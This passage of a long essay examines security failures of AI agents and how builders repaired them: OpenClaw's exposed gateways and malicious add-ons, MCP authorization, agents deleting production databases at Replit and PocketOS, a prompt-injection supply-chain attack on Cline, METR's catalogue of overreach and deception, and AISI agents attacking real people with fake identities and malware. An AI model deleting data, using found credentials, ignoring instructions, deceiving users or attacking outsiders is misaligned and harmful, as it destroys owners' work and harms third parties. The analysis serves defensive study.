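| Reported 12 February | SecurityScorecard | over 135,000 |
| Late March | Etay Maor of Cato Networks, searching Censys | almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |

The 135,000 figure that a Hacker News commenter couldn't trace in April therefore came from SecurityScorecard. The two March figures differ by a factor of about eight, although both rely on Censys. The lower one counts installations that Censys confirmed by examining how the software responded, so Maor's search probably matched many things that weren't live copies of OpenClaw. The apparent halving of exposure between February and March could also be due to the two firms' different methods.

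eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026) reports that most of the installations in the January count still required a token, so being able to reach a control panel didn't necessarily mean being able to use it. ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw's Security Crisis* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 of the 135,000 were directly exploitable through one serious flaw, which let a malicious web page steal the owner's token and take control of the agent.

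The default settings were only part of the problem. OpenClaw accepted only local connections by default, and its documentation recommended safer ways to connect from outside. Techzine reports that the web-page flaw worked even with that restriction. The maintainers released a fix on 29 January, but most of the installations in SecurityScorecard's data were running older versions.

By then, according to TechCrunch's *OpenClaw’s AI assistants are now building their own social network*, a maintainer known as Shadow was warning that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who didn't understand how to use a command line. Steinberger said of the arrival of such users that "the cat's out of the bag", according to flyingpenguin. The warning was honest, but people who ignored it or never saw it still got the same settings as everyone else.

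### Add-ons with the owner's access

OpenClaw users can extend their agents through ClawHub, a public store of add-ons called skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when needed. Users can also install plugins, whose code runs inside the gateway. The January guide advised people to treat plugins as trusted code and install them only from sources they trusted. That advice is workable when a friend wrote the add-on, but hard to follow in a store full of strangers' work.

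An attacker who publishes a skill doesn't have to break into anything, because the agent already has its owner's access. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that O'Reilly demonstrated the problem by planting a backdoor through the store. The security firm Koi counted 341 malicious skills around the beginning of February, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. ClawSpiral lists the store's size as 2,857 skills, so about 12% were malicious. The share of installations that involved a malicious skill could be much higher or lower, since these reports don't include install counts for each skill.

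*Peter Steinberger*, OpenClaw's list of his posts, records a partnership with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check every skill. At the end of March, OpenClaw also began blocking add-ons by default when its own scan found something critical. Users can override the block with an option whose name begins with "dangerously". *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* describes the next step, in which the store can quarantine a particular version and the installer refuses it. Add-ons from other sites can still avoid the store's checks.

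Checking thousands of existing skills takes a lot of work. In one month in spring 2026, the maintainers closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub, and about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. Tightening permissions so that the agent can't run commands would also break any skill that runs a script. Each useful skill of that kind gives users another reason to object to the change.

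### A tighter default and its reversal

In early March 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers tried a more restrictive default. Version 2026.3.2 gave new local installations a "messaging" profile, which let the agent hold conversations but not run commands or edit files until the owner changed the setting.

CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026), from an unofficial site about the software, collects users' reactions. One user filed a bug report saying that the agent had become a chat-only assistant. Another asked the agent to read a file in its own workspace, and it replied that it had no tool for reading files. People in public threads called the agent "dumb now". CoClaw didn't count the complaints or compare them with the number of satisfied users, but the maintainers evidently took them seriously. OpenClaw later changed the default profile to "coding", which restored file and command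 tools for new installations but not the unrestricted access of the "full" profile.

OpenClaw had made a smaller reversal a few days before the March release. Version 2026.2.24 stopped the agent from sending direct messages during its scheduled check-ins, and the next version allowed them again.

When users lose a permission, they notice within minutes and file a bug report, but they rarely report excessive access or silent theft. Maintainers who respond to complaints will therefore get far more requests for looser settings than for tighter ones. Security researchers put some pressure on maintainers to tighten settings, though Steinberger tended to distrust their most alarming reports.

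GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) describes the same conflict. Tighter limits on the agent's workspace brought complaints, while looser ones risked incidents. Steinberger called finding a default that was both convenient and safe enough "a hard game". Users might have accepted the tighter limits more easily if the agent had asked for each permission when it first needed it, as CoClaw suggested.

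By May, the messaging profile, formerly a tighter default, was back in OpenClaw's security guide as part of a "hardened baseline" that users could copy into their settings. The same guide advised starting with the smallest access that works and widening it later. Yet by default the agent could run commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval, which the guide described as "intentional UX" (user experience) and not a vulnerability in itself.

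The restrictions that lasted mostly kept strangers out. The maintainers kept the login requirement and the pairing codes, which took owners little effort after setup. They reversed the restrictions that got in owners' way every day. This makes sense if the owner's main worry is an intruder, but it gives less protection against prompt injection through an email the owner asked the agent to read.

### An assumption that kept coming back

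Changing a default doesn't remove the assumption behind it from the rest of the code. The maintainers stopped the gateway from trusting proxied connections in January, but on 17 February a security advisory described the same mistake in a component for receiving Apple iMessages. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), that component accepted anything that appeared to come from the local machine, so an outsider connecting through a proxy could insert messages without the password.

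A related flaw lasted until version 2026.5.18. Some owners had the proxy confirm who was connecting and configured the gateway to accept that confirmation. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains that when both ran on one machine, any other program there could forge the proxy's confirmation. The maintainers' fix rejects such local connections unless the owner explicitly allows them.

The documentation also became harder to manage. OpenClaw's security guide grew from 12 KiB on 12 January to 63 KiB on 10 March. The March version opened with a warning that the software was for one trusted owner. By October the maintainers had split the guide into many pages.

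Meanwhile, the product was moving towards shared use. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, describes the August release as easier to install, with cloud sessions that several people could share. The release added a sandbox for untrusted code, but the maintainers left it off by default. A new store for passwords and keys kept them unencrypted on disk.

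In the notes for version 2026.9.2, OpenClaw's maintainers warn that agents with certain tools can read other users' conversations unless the owner narrows the settings. They say that people who don't trust one another need separate gateways. That is consistent with the original design, but a team that adopts shared sessions may not realise that the software treats the whole team as one person.

OpenClaw was nevertheless much safer by autumn than it had been in January. The security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in the code, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The maintainers fixed everything that needed action. In one recurring fault, limits on a request sometimes disappeared when the agent carried it out in several steps. By October, most of the network defaults were conservative, as OpenClaw's *Security*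 described them. The gateway accepted only local connections on an ordinary installation, and most chat channels required unknown senders to pair. Container images, ready-made packages for servers, still accepted outside connections by default.

### MCP without a login

The Model Context Protocol went through a similar change. Anthropic's first specification, from November 2024, left authentication (establishing who is calling) and authorization (deciding what they may do) out of the core protocol, though developers could arrange their own methods. The omission mattered little when an agent started an MCP server on its user's own computer and nobody else could connect to it, but much more when developers put MCP servers on the internet.

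The March 2025 revision added optional support for authorization based on OAuth, a widely used standard in which a service issues limited tokens so that users don't have to share passwords. The June 2025 revision addressed the risk of a malicious server receiving a token and using it somewhere else. It required clients that used the authorization system to name the server each token was for, and servers to reject tokens meant for others. The November 2025 revision let clients request extra permissions as they needed them, so users no longer had to grant everything at the start.

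Surveys of deployed servers suggest that many developers were slow to follow. In July 2025, the security firm Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet and checked 119 by hand, all of which listed their tools without requiring a login. Some, such as servers for searching documentation, may have been public on purpose, and seeing a list of tools is less serious than being able to use them. But the list can still help an attacker choose a target, for example by showing that a server offers access to a database.

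Later that year, Astrix Security examined more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers. About 88% needed credentials, but 53% relied on fixed keys or similar long-lived secrets, and only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures overstate the neglect somewhat, because many of the servers run locally, and the specification tells developers of local servers to take credentials from the surrounding system rather than use OAuth. Still, anyone who steals a fixed key can usually keep using it until the owner replaces it.

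OpenClaw's maintainers can change the default in the next release, but a standard's maintainers have to publish a new requirement and wait for thousands of independent developers to implement it. Anthropic could reasonably leave authorization out of a protocol for local tools, and OAuth would have made the first version harder to adopt. But OAuth already existed as a working defence, so Anthropic probably delayed adding authorization because it wanted people to build with the protocol before it settled the harder parts.

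### Moltbook's open database

A builder may have little time to reconsider an early choice. Matt Schlicht created Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by telling an agent running on OpenClaw to build it, and said he hadn't written any of the code. Krebs on Security reports that the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents less than a week later.

In early February 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. The site's public code contained a database key. Such a key is harmless if the developer also restricts which records visitors can reach, but Moltbook had no working restrictions. Wiz could read private messages, 35,000 email addresses, and about 1.5 million tokens that controlled agents' accounts. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

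The missing defence was a standard database feature, and a brief security review would probably have caught the omission. Schlicht may not have known the feature existed, since the agent wrote the code. If so, the cause was ignorance more than optimism, although releasing unreviewed code requires some confidence that it will be all right. The agents' owners, about 17,000 people by Wiz's count, were the ones at risk, and they could not inspect the database before signing up.

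### The case for releasing early

OpenClaw's own *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* argues that the project became safer so quickly because it is open. Much of what happened supports this. An outsider found the proxy flaw, and the January release that followed included 34 security-related changes. By 30 April the maintainers had published 535 security advisories and rejected another 746 as invalid. Nvidia and Tencent, among others, contributed engineers, and it is hard to imagine them doing so for a private weekend project.

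But Steinberger's own guide had described the missing login on 12 January, two weeks before the maintainers fixed it, so public attention mainly gave them a reason to hurry. Attackers can also read open code. When Fogel and Cohen set up a fake gateway as bait, the first probes arrived within minutes, and some of the attackers' requests matched real functions in the source code. Openness is also separate from the choice of defaults, since researchers could have examined the code just as easily if every new installation had required a password.

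Another defence is that hobby software carries no promise of safety. Steinberger made no such promise, and the January guide called running an agent with this much access "spicy" and described the project as an experiment. Someone who gives away a weekend project owes its users less than a company owes its paying customers.

This defence weakened as the project grew. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, as Willison noted at the time, and a non-profit foundation with full-time staff later took over OpenClaw. According to the project, companies were running the software in production by spring. Even in January, the private messages on an exposed machine included those of friends and colleagues who had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

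The claim that early restrictions might have ended the project is harder to test, because nobody released a restricted version in November 2025. The March reversal is the best evidence for it. People wanted an agent that did things. If Steinberger had started with the messaging profile, new users whose agents couldn't open a file might well have given up, and OpenClaw might have remained just a chatbot.

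The login requirement is evidence against a broader version of the claim. OpenClaw had just over 100,000 stars a few days after the maintainers made login compulsory, and about 388,000 by 26 August. Stars measure interest, not use, but there is no sign that the requirement drove people away. Claude Code also asked for approval by default during its first year and still attracted many heavy users. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer is usually at the keyboard to approve an action, while OpenClaw's owner may be out with only a phone.

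Steinberger's early choices therefore need different explanations. Broad access to files and commands was the point of the product, and there was no complete defence against prompt injection. Neither reason explains why the login was optional. Passwords were familiar and easy to add, and Steinberger was protecting his own machine, so he had good reason to use one. He may have been optimistic about who would connect, or he may not have been thinking about strangers yet. The second seems more likely for November, when there weren't any, but by mid-January he was writing a security guide for them.

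## What gets repaired after an agent causes harm

OpenClaw's maintainers required a login only after outsiders found hundreds of exposed control panels, although the project's guide had already described the weakness. Other companies have also fixed a known weakness within days of a public accident. But some very similar accidents have led to little more than advice to keep backups.

Much of the evidence comes from postmortems, which are written accounts of an incident, its causes and what people changed afterwards. These accounts are rarely neutral. A company writing about its own product has customers to keep, and a founder who has just lost a database may write before anyone knows whether the data is recoverable.

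### Replit's shared database

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit. Replit hosts apps and has an agent that writes them from plain-language descriptions. According to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the app's production database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held the app's live data, including 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies.

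At the time, each Replit app had one database for both testing and live use, so the agent could change live data during ordinary development. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning no changes, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran destructive commands when some queries came back empty. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he restored it manually.

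The agent also wrote that it had panicked, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". These statements are weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates explanations of its own behaviour the same way it generates any other text. This agent had also just been wrong about whether a rollback was possible.

People disagreed about who was at fault. Lemkin said on X that he would never trust Replit again, though SaaStr later wondered whether it was partly to blame for not suspecting that the two databases were one. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility. In a post that NDTV reproduces, he wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and said that staff had worked over the weekend to start separating development databases from production ones. He also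 promised Lemkin a refund.

*July 2025 Summaries* (2025) from Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, dates Replit's launch announcement to 21 July, three days after Lemkin posted about the deletion. New apps got separate databases first. By 1 August, Replit (2025) had also given the agent access to its documentation and redesigned the database screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart.

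However, Replit had been working on the separation before the accident. In *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, a thread on Replit's forum, the owner of an online basketball game asks how to test changes without ruining players' progress. Someone replies that a Replit employee is already testing a database split, and links to a post on X whose ID number dates it to about 2 July. The accident may still have brought the launch forward.

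Separate test and live databases are a standard defence in web development, but Replit had a reason to start without them. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* explains that a single database made changes simpler. With two, every change to the structure of the test database has to reach the live one without damaging the data there, and Replit had to automate this for users who may never have heard of the problem.

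The repair has placed few limits on users since then. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production database but can't modify the original. Users can still edit live data by hand. When they publish an update, Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for their approval. If they remove a whole database by mistake, they have seven days to ask for it back. Some older apps took longer to fix, and copies of an app could share the original's database until June 2026.

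Replit's fixes limited the damage an agent could do when it ignored instructions, but did not make it follow a code freeze. SaaStr welcomed Replit's plan for a mode in which users could only discuss changes with the agent, but doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

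The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. It searched for a token that would allow this, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live data, and deleting it also deleted the backups, leaving Crane with a three-month-old copy.

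This was an accident, because the agent had misjudged what the volume contained, but it had also gone beyond its instructions. Nobody had asked it to delete anything or given it that token. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

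Crane blamed both vendors. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and he had used an expensive model with explicit safety rules. Railway had let one command delete a production volume without confirmation, kept the backups in the same place, and accepted a token he had created only to manage web addresses. He also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. The text shows that the rules were available to the model, but like the Replit agent's account of panic, it is poor evidence of why the model broke them.

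Others blamed Crane. The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, criticised Railway's token design but was also surprised that he had stored the token with his code. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum, one customer thought people would be fine if they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The thread also included a request for tokens with narrower permissions.

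In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that customers could already restrict a token to a workspace, a project or one environment in a project. Crane's token covered his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token too much access. But the options he lists for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, not which actions it allows, so a token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the site's data.

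Railway made its most important repair within days. Its dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately. Railway gave the API the same delay and also delayed the deletion of backups. It recovered PocketOS's data, but promised only to review how customers choose what a token can access.

An agent could therefore still find a token with excessive permissions and try to delete a live volume, but the owner would have two days to notice. The delay uses some storage but does not stop the agent from doing useful work. Railway already delayed deletions made through the dashboard, and the only apparent reason it left the API without the same protection is that the API was older and scripts relied on its behaviour.

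The repair covers only some kinds of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had deleted data inside a database, while the volume holding it stayed intact. Someone replied that Railway could not reverse individual commands unless the customer had backups. docrocket-mad suggested that Railway add a default safeguard against destructive commands, or a default backup service.

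Railway may have had an earlier warning, too. *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread johanstivenrengifo posted in about March 2026, reports that Railway's own agent responded to a question about a connection error by deleting a database and its disk. The thread has no public replies, but its author marked it as solved, so Railway may have helped privately. Crane's account, by contrast, spread widely on X and Hacker News. Railway added the delay to its API only after Crane's loss, although the customer in March could see the loss too. Two cases are too few to prove that publicity made the difference.

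### 48,218 files on one computer

Much less evidence survives about a deletion in September 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that a developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of their files in 103 seconds, and later took the post down. Such claims can be wrong, as when another person who had publicly blamed Claude Code for destroying work later traced the fault to their own tool.

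According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the developer asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, and most of the tasks went well. The problem arose when the agent rebuilt a test environment containing Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to files elsewhere. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, attributes the loss to a cleanup script that the agent wrote. The script treated the junctions as real folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found. It also damaged the project's Git repository, so the developer couldn't recover the history.

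Reddit commenters mostly blamed the developer. Fadilpašić (2026) summed up the reaction in *'I broke something'* with a slang acronym for people who bring trouble on themselves. Commenters said the developer should have kept a copy on a service such as GitHub before letting an agent near live code. They were right that this would have taken little effort and saved much of the work. But the advice protects only people who follow it, and SC Media UK mentions no change to Claude Code.

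Other users had already reported similar losses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes one from August, in which the developer was trying to prevent this kind of accident. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another, in which the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup.

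The problem extends beyond Claude. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, collects reports about Codex, the company's coding agent. One poster says that everything in a friend's Documents folder disappeared on the day they first used Codex, although they had not given it full access. The timing alone doesn't prove that Codex was responsible.

These losses were just as visible as Lemkin's and Crane's, so visibility can't fully explain why Replit and Railway acted quickly. Each company runs the systems that hold its customers' data and could protect thousands of customers with one change. On a personal computer, by contrast, the agent's developer, the operating system's developer and the owner each control only part of the problem.

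A fix for local files would also interfere with more of the agent's work. A coding agent constantly deletes old build files and tests, and people would soon stop reading the prompts if they had to approve each deletion. A sandbox containing only the test environment could have stopped the September deletion, but developers often need the agent to work on the whole project, and a sandbox containing all of it would not have saved the live files. Automatic backups outside the agent's reach would be less disruptive, though someone would have to store them.

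### A compromised token at Cline

Accidents tend to be obvious, but an attacker may prefer that nobody notices. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. In the early hours of 17 February 2026, someone used a compromised publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the release contained one change, an instruction to also install OpenClaw.

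The attacker apparently used prompt injection and the project's GitHub automation to get the token. Developers who downloaded the release made no mistake, but they received an extra agent they hadn't asked for along with a working copy of Cline that was identical to the previous version except for the installation step.

The security firm StepSecurity noticed first. Likhith (2026), writing for the firm, says its monitoring system flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication. Cline's maintainers took about eight hours to publish a clean version, deprecate the bad one and revoke the token. The bad version was downloaded about 4,000 times in that period, but fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages and some people download them repeatedly. Plushcap's *Post-mortem* adds that the attack did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors.

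Cline emphasised that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that nobody had received malicious code. That is some comfort, but users still had an agent on their work computers that they hadn't installed and that could run commands. The harm stayed small mainly because the attacker chose to add OpenClaw. With the same token, the attacker could have released a version that quietly copied passwords.

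The maintainers replaced the token and, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, changed their publishing process to support OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm its identity to another. The release system can then get a short-lived credential each time it publishes, so it no longer needs a permanent token that someone could steal. Two days after the attack, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, warned users about the bad release.

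This change took some work to set up but didn't inconvenience Cline's users. It wouldn't stop an attacker who gained control of the release system, and it doesn't help a model distinguish a stranger's instructions from its owner's. Like Replit, the maintainers limited the damage a misled or mistaken agent could do but didn't fix the underlying weakness in the model, for which nobody had a complete fix.

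### When agents exceed their instructions

METR, which tests AI models, has the largest collection of cases in which an agent knowingly went too far. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 by June 2026. METR scored each for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid discovery). Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

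METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, if someone had been using it. This is encouraging, but METR could only include incidents that somebody had caught, so any that an agent successfully hid would be missing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026 while giving agents cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents ran on isolated virtual machines, which protected AISI's other systems, but they had open access to the internet. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities.

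In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 fraction is not a reliable estimate of the model's normal rate of misbehaviour, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not fully independent. Some agents found accounts and files that an earlier agent had left for them.

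In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, recognised the code as malware and warned the maintainer. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit him. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

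The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. They had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

AISI gave several causes. The agents were persistent, and the challenge was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going outside the exercise. But other agents went outside the exercise even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet to deceive people, because AISI hadn't thought models with safety training would need to be told.

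Willison was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. With that access open and the filters off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". AISI largely agreed, and wrote that it had once judged the risk acceptable but had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. That resembles normalization of deviance, but builders' enthusiasm for their own products can't explain it, because AISI's job is to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

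The missing defence also existed already. AISI used detailed network controls in its other evaluations but had left them out of this kind to make the tests more realistic. After the incident it began adding them, along with live monitoring that can block an action and checks that each challenge can be solved by the intended route. Staff must now justify internet access each time. These repairs have a bigger drawback than delaying a deletion, because a test on a restricted network may underestimate what a capable attacker could do.

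### Where the blame goes

PocketOS lost its database because several things went wrong together. The agent decided to delete a volume, Crane had left a token where the agent could find it, the token gave it too much access, and Railway carried out the command immediately. Changing any one of these would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller. People who argue about which one was the real cause are often also arguing about who should do the repair.

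If the cause is user error, the obvious repair is to teach users better habits or help them choose safer permissions. Examples include Reddit's advice about backups, Replit's clearer database screen, and Railway's promise to reconsider its token settings. Lemkin drew a similar lesson and later warned people to be completely sure what data an agent can access, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports.

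This explanation appeals to other builders because it lets them think the same thing won't happen to them. Someone who keeps remote backups has good reason to feel safer than the developer who lost 48,218 files. But backups don't prevent theft, and even a careful user can misunderstand a vendor's settings. Crane said he had no idea his token could delete a volume, and Railway admitted its design had made the mistake easy.

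When people say that the model went rogue, they look for a way to fix the model. The company that trains it might penalise such behaviour, or the company that builds the agent might write stricter instructions. Replit gave its agent documentation to stop it from giving users false information about rollbacks. AISI is working with Anthropic and OpenAI to understand why their models attacked strangers. These efforts matter most for agents that act in many different places, because nobody can delay every action an agent might take.

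Better behaviour is hard to guarantee, though. Lemkin had given his instructions repeatedly and in capitals, and Crane's project had written rules against destructive actions. If a better model reduced the chance of a disastrous deletion from one session in 10,000 to one in 100,000, a million sessions would still produce about ten disasters, down from about 100. If the host keeps deleted data for two days, most of those ten could become minor annoyances. Crane similarly concluded that instructions to the model cannot be the only safety layer.

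People who blame the harm on bad architecture respond with isolation, separate databases and delayed deletion. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues that these disasters "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." He wrote this for Prisma, which makes database tools. Madden says the latest version of Prisma's software has no command for resetting a database and verifies every step when a developer changes a database's structure.

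Prisma has a commercial interest here, but the argument is sound for accidents of this kind. Withholding a destructive command from an agent protects the data whether the agent is confused, careless or following an attacker's instructions. However, each protection covers only the route its designers thought of. Railway had protected its dashboard and overlooked its API, and the PocketOS agent could still have emptied the database from inside without deleting the volume.

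Sometimes the available repair affects who gets blamed. Masad could easily say that the deletion should never have been possible, because Replit was already testing the separation that would prevent it. Railway likewise had a working 48-hour delay to copy. A company without a ready fix has more reason to blame the user or the model. Each company also tends to repair what it controls, because Railway can't retrain Claude and Anthropic can't change how Railway deletes a volume.

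The speed of a repair is therefore an ambiguous sign of a company's attitude to risk. Replit and Railway may have neglected the danger because they were optimistic, or because no customer with a large audience had yet complained. In either case, fixing things later worked fairly well for both companies, since the data was recoverable and the same deletion became much harder to repeat. But the car rental businesses had a chaotic Saturday before Railway restored their data.

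### The incidents that nobody publishes

Published incidents are a biased sample. A missing database is hard to overlook and makes a good story, but victims may never discover that a password was stolen. Suppose agents cause 1,000 deletions and 1,000 thefts, victims notice 90% of the deletions and 10% of the thefts, and one in 20 of those who notice publishes an account. Readers would see 45 deletions and five thefts, and might conclude that deletion was nine times as common.

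The public record of incidents also depends on what companies are willing to publish. Twenty-one of METR's 44 incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it releases with its models, and only three come from an OpenAI blog post. This difference may reflect how much each company discloses more than how its models behave. METR also selected 18 cases from its own tests, choosing interesting ones from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. It warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

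The sample of repairs is probably biased in the same direction. A company is more likely to write a postmortem when it has a fix to announce or when the victim has many followers. Hosting companies could provide better evidence by reporting how often customers ask them to reverse a deletion, and how many of those deletions were made by agents. These reports would still leave out thefts, since they involve no deletion to reverse.

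The table compares the five main cases.

| Incident | Type of failure | Visibility of the harm | Cost of repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Accidental destruction | High: the customer noticed and posted about it on X | Moderate engineering work; the agent can no longer edit live data | Separate test and live databases, better rollback, documentation for the agent |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Accidental destruction, with a token the agent found for itself | High: rental businesses lost their bookings | Low: two days of extra storage | 48-hour delay before the API deletes volumes or backups |
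| Claude Code, September 2026 | Accidental destruction | High for the developer, but known only from a deleted post | Low for a remote backup; higher for limits on deleting local files | Advice to keep remote backups |
| Cline, February 2026 | Hostile input | Low for users; a security firm noticed within minutes | Low: setup work for the maintainers | Clean release, revoked token, support for short-lived publishing credentials |
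| AISI, July 2026 | Action beyond instructions | Low for AISI for up to three days; outsiders saw the malicious code | Moderate: more staff work and possibly less realistic tests | Network controls, live monitoring and checks on each challenge |

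## Defences that came from the builders themselves

Builders also find many of the dangers and write many of the defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, for instance, searched for exposed OpenClaw control panels and planted a backdoor through the project's add-on store to show it was possible. The hackers Levy described took systems apart to improve them, and people find security flaws in much the same way. If the same culture produces both hasty releases and the people who quickly find their flaws, it can't fully explain why some risks go unguarded.

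### Full disclosure and the L0pht

In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could describe a security flaw. Until then, people mostly reported flaws to the vendor or to the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, whose advisories were often vague. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, describe how Bugtraq brought hackers together with system administrators, academics and vendors' staff. Its supporters practised what they called full disclosure, publishing the details of a flaw so that defenders could check their systems and vendors would feel pressure to fix it.

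Critics said that full disclosure armed attackers and that overworked administrators couldn't keep up. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, replied that the honest person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it, so secrecy may protect attackers who already know about it. Rauch, whose company ran Bugtraq, compared full disclosure to open-source software, because programmers learn from seeing one another's mistakes. For example, Rauch wrote that public discussion had taught many programmers to avoid buffer overruns, in which a program copies more data into a piece of memory than it can hold, and that new cases had "slowed to a trickle". This claim was premature, as the Code Red worm spread through a buffer overrun in Microsoft's web server two years later.

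This tradition's best-known public appearance came on 19 May 1998, when seven members of the L0pht, a Massachusetts hacker group, testified to a Senate committee under names such as Mudge, Kingpin and Space Rogue. According to the Senate transcript, *S. Hrg. 105-609*, Mudge told the senators that "all we really are is just curious." Out of curiosity, they had written L0phtCrack, a program that recovered Windows NT passwords in days or hours, when experts had said it would take thousands of years. Companies and government agencies used it to test their own passwords.

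Mudge said vendors often fixed a flaw only after the L0pht had made it public. Many of the missing protections were simple, but selling insecure software was cheaper, speed to market mattered, and nobody held the vendors liable. The L0pht's members, who loved taking software apart, gave this incentive explanation 28 years before the dispute over OpenClaw. They wanted companies to be held liable when their products failed.

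The group also said that any one of its members could make the Internet unusable nationwide within 30 minutes. CBS News' *Hackers* reported that some security experts thought such claims might be exaggerated. The senators took the warning seriously, but a 2015 story in the Daily Herald called what followed "a tragedy of missed opportunity".

Some evidence suggests that publicity gets flaws fixed, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. It also found that open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones. But Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) found that, in the same data, publicly disclosed flaws went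 unpatched for longer than private ones, perhaps because people reported the most serious flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After trying to correct for severity, the blog concluded that publicity did help, but its model fitted poorly and its published coefficients seem to show the opposite.

Microsoft, the hackers' favourite target in the 1990s, eventually hired some of them. AI companies now routinely invite outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes flaws that outsiders reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. Three let code from a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for that agreement.

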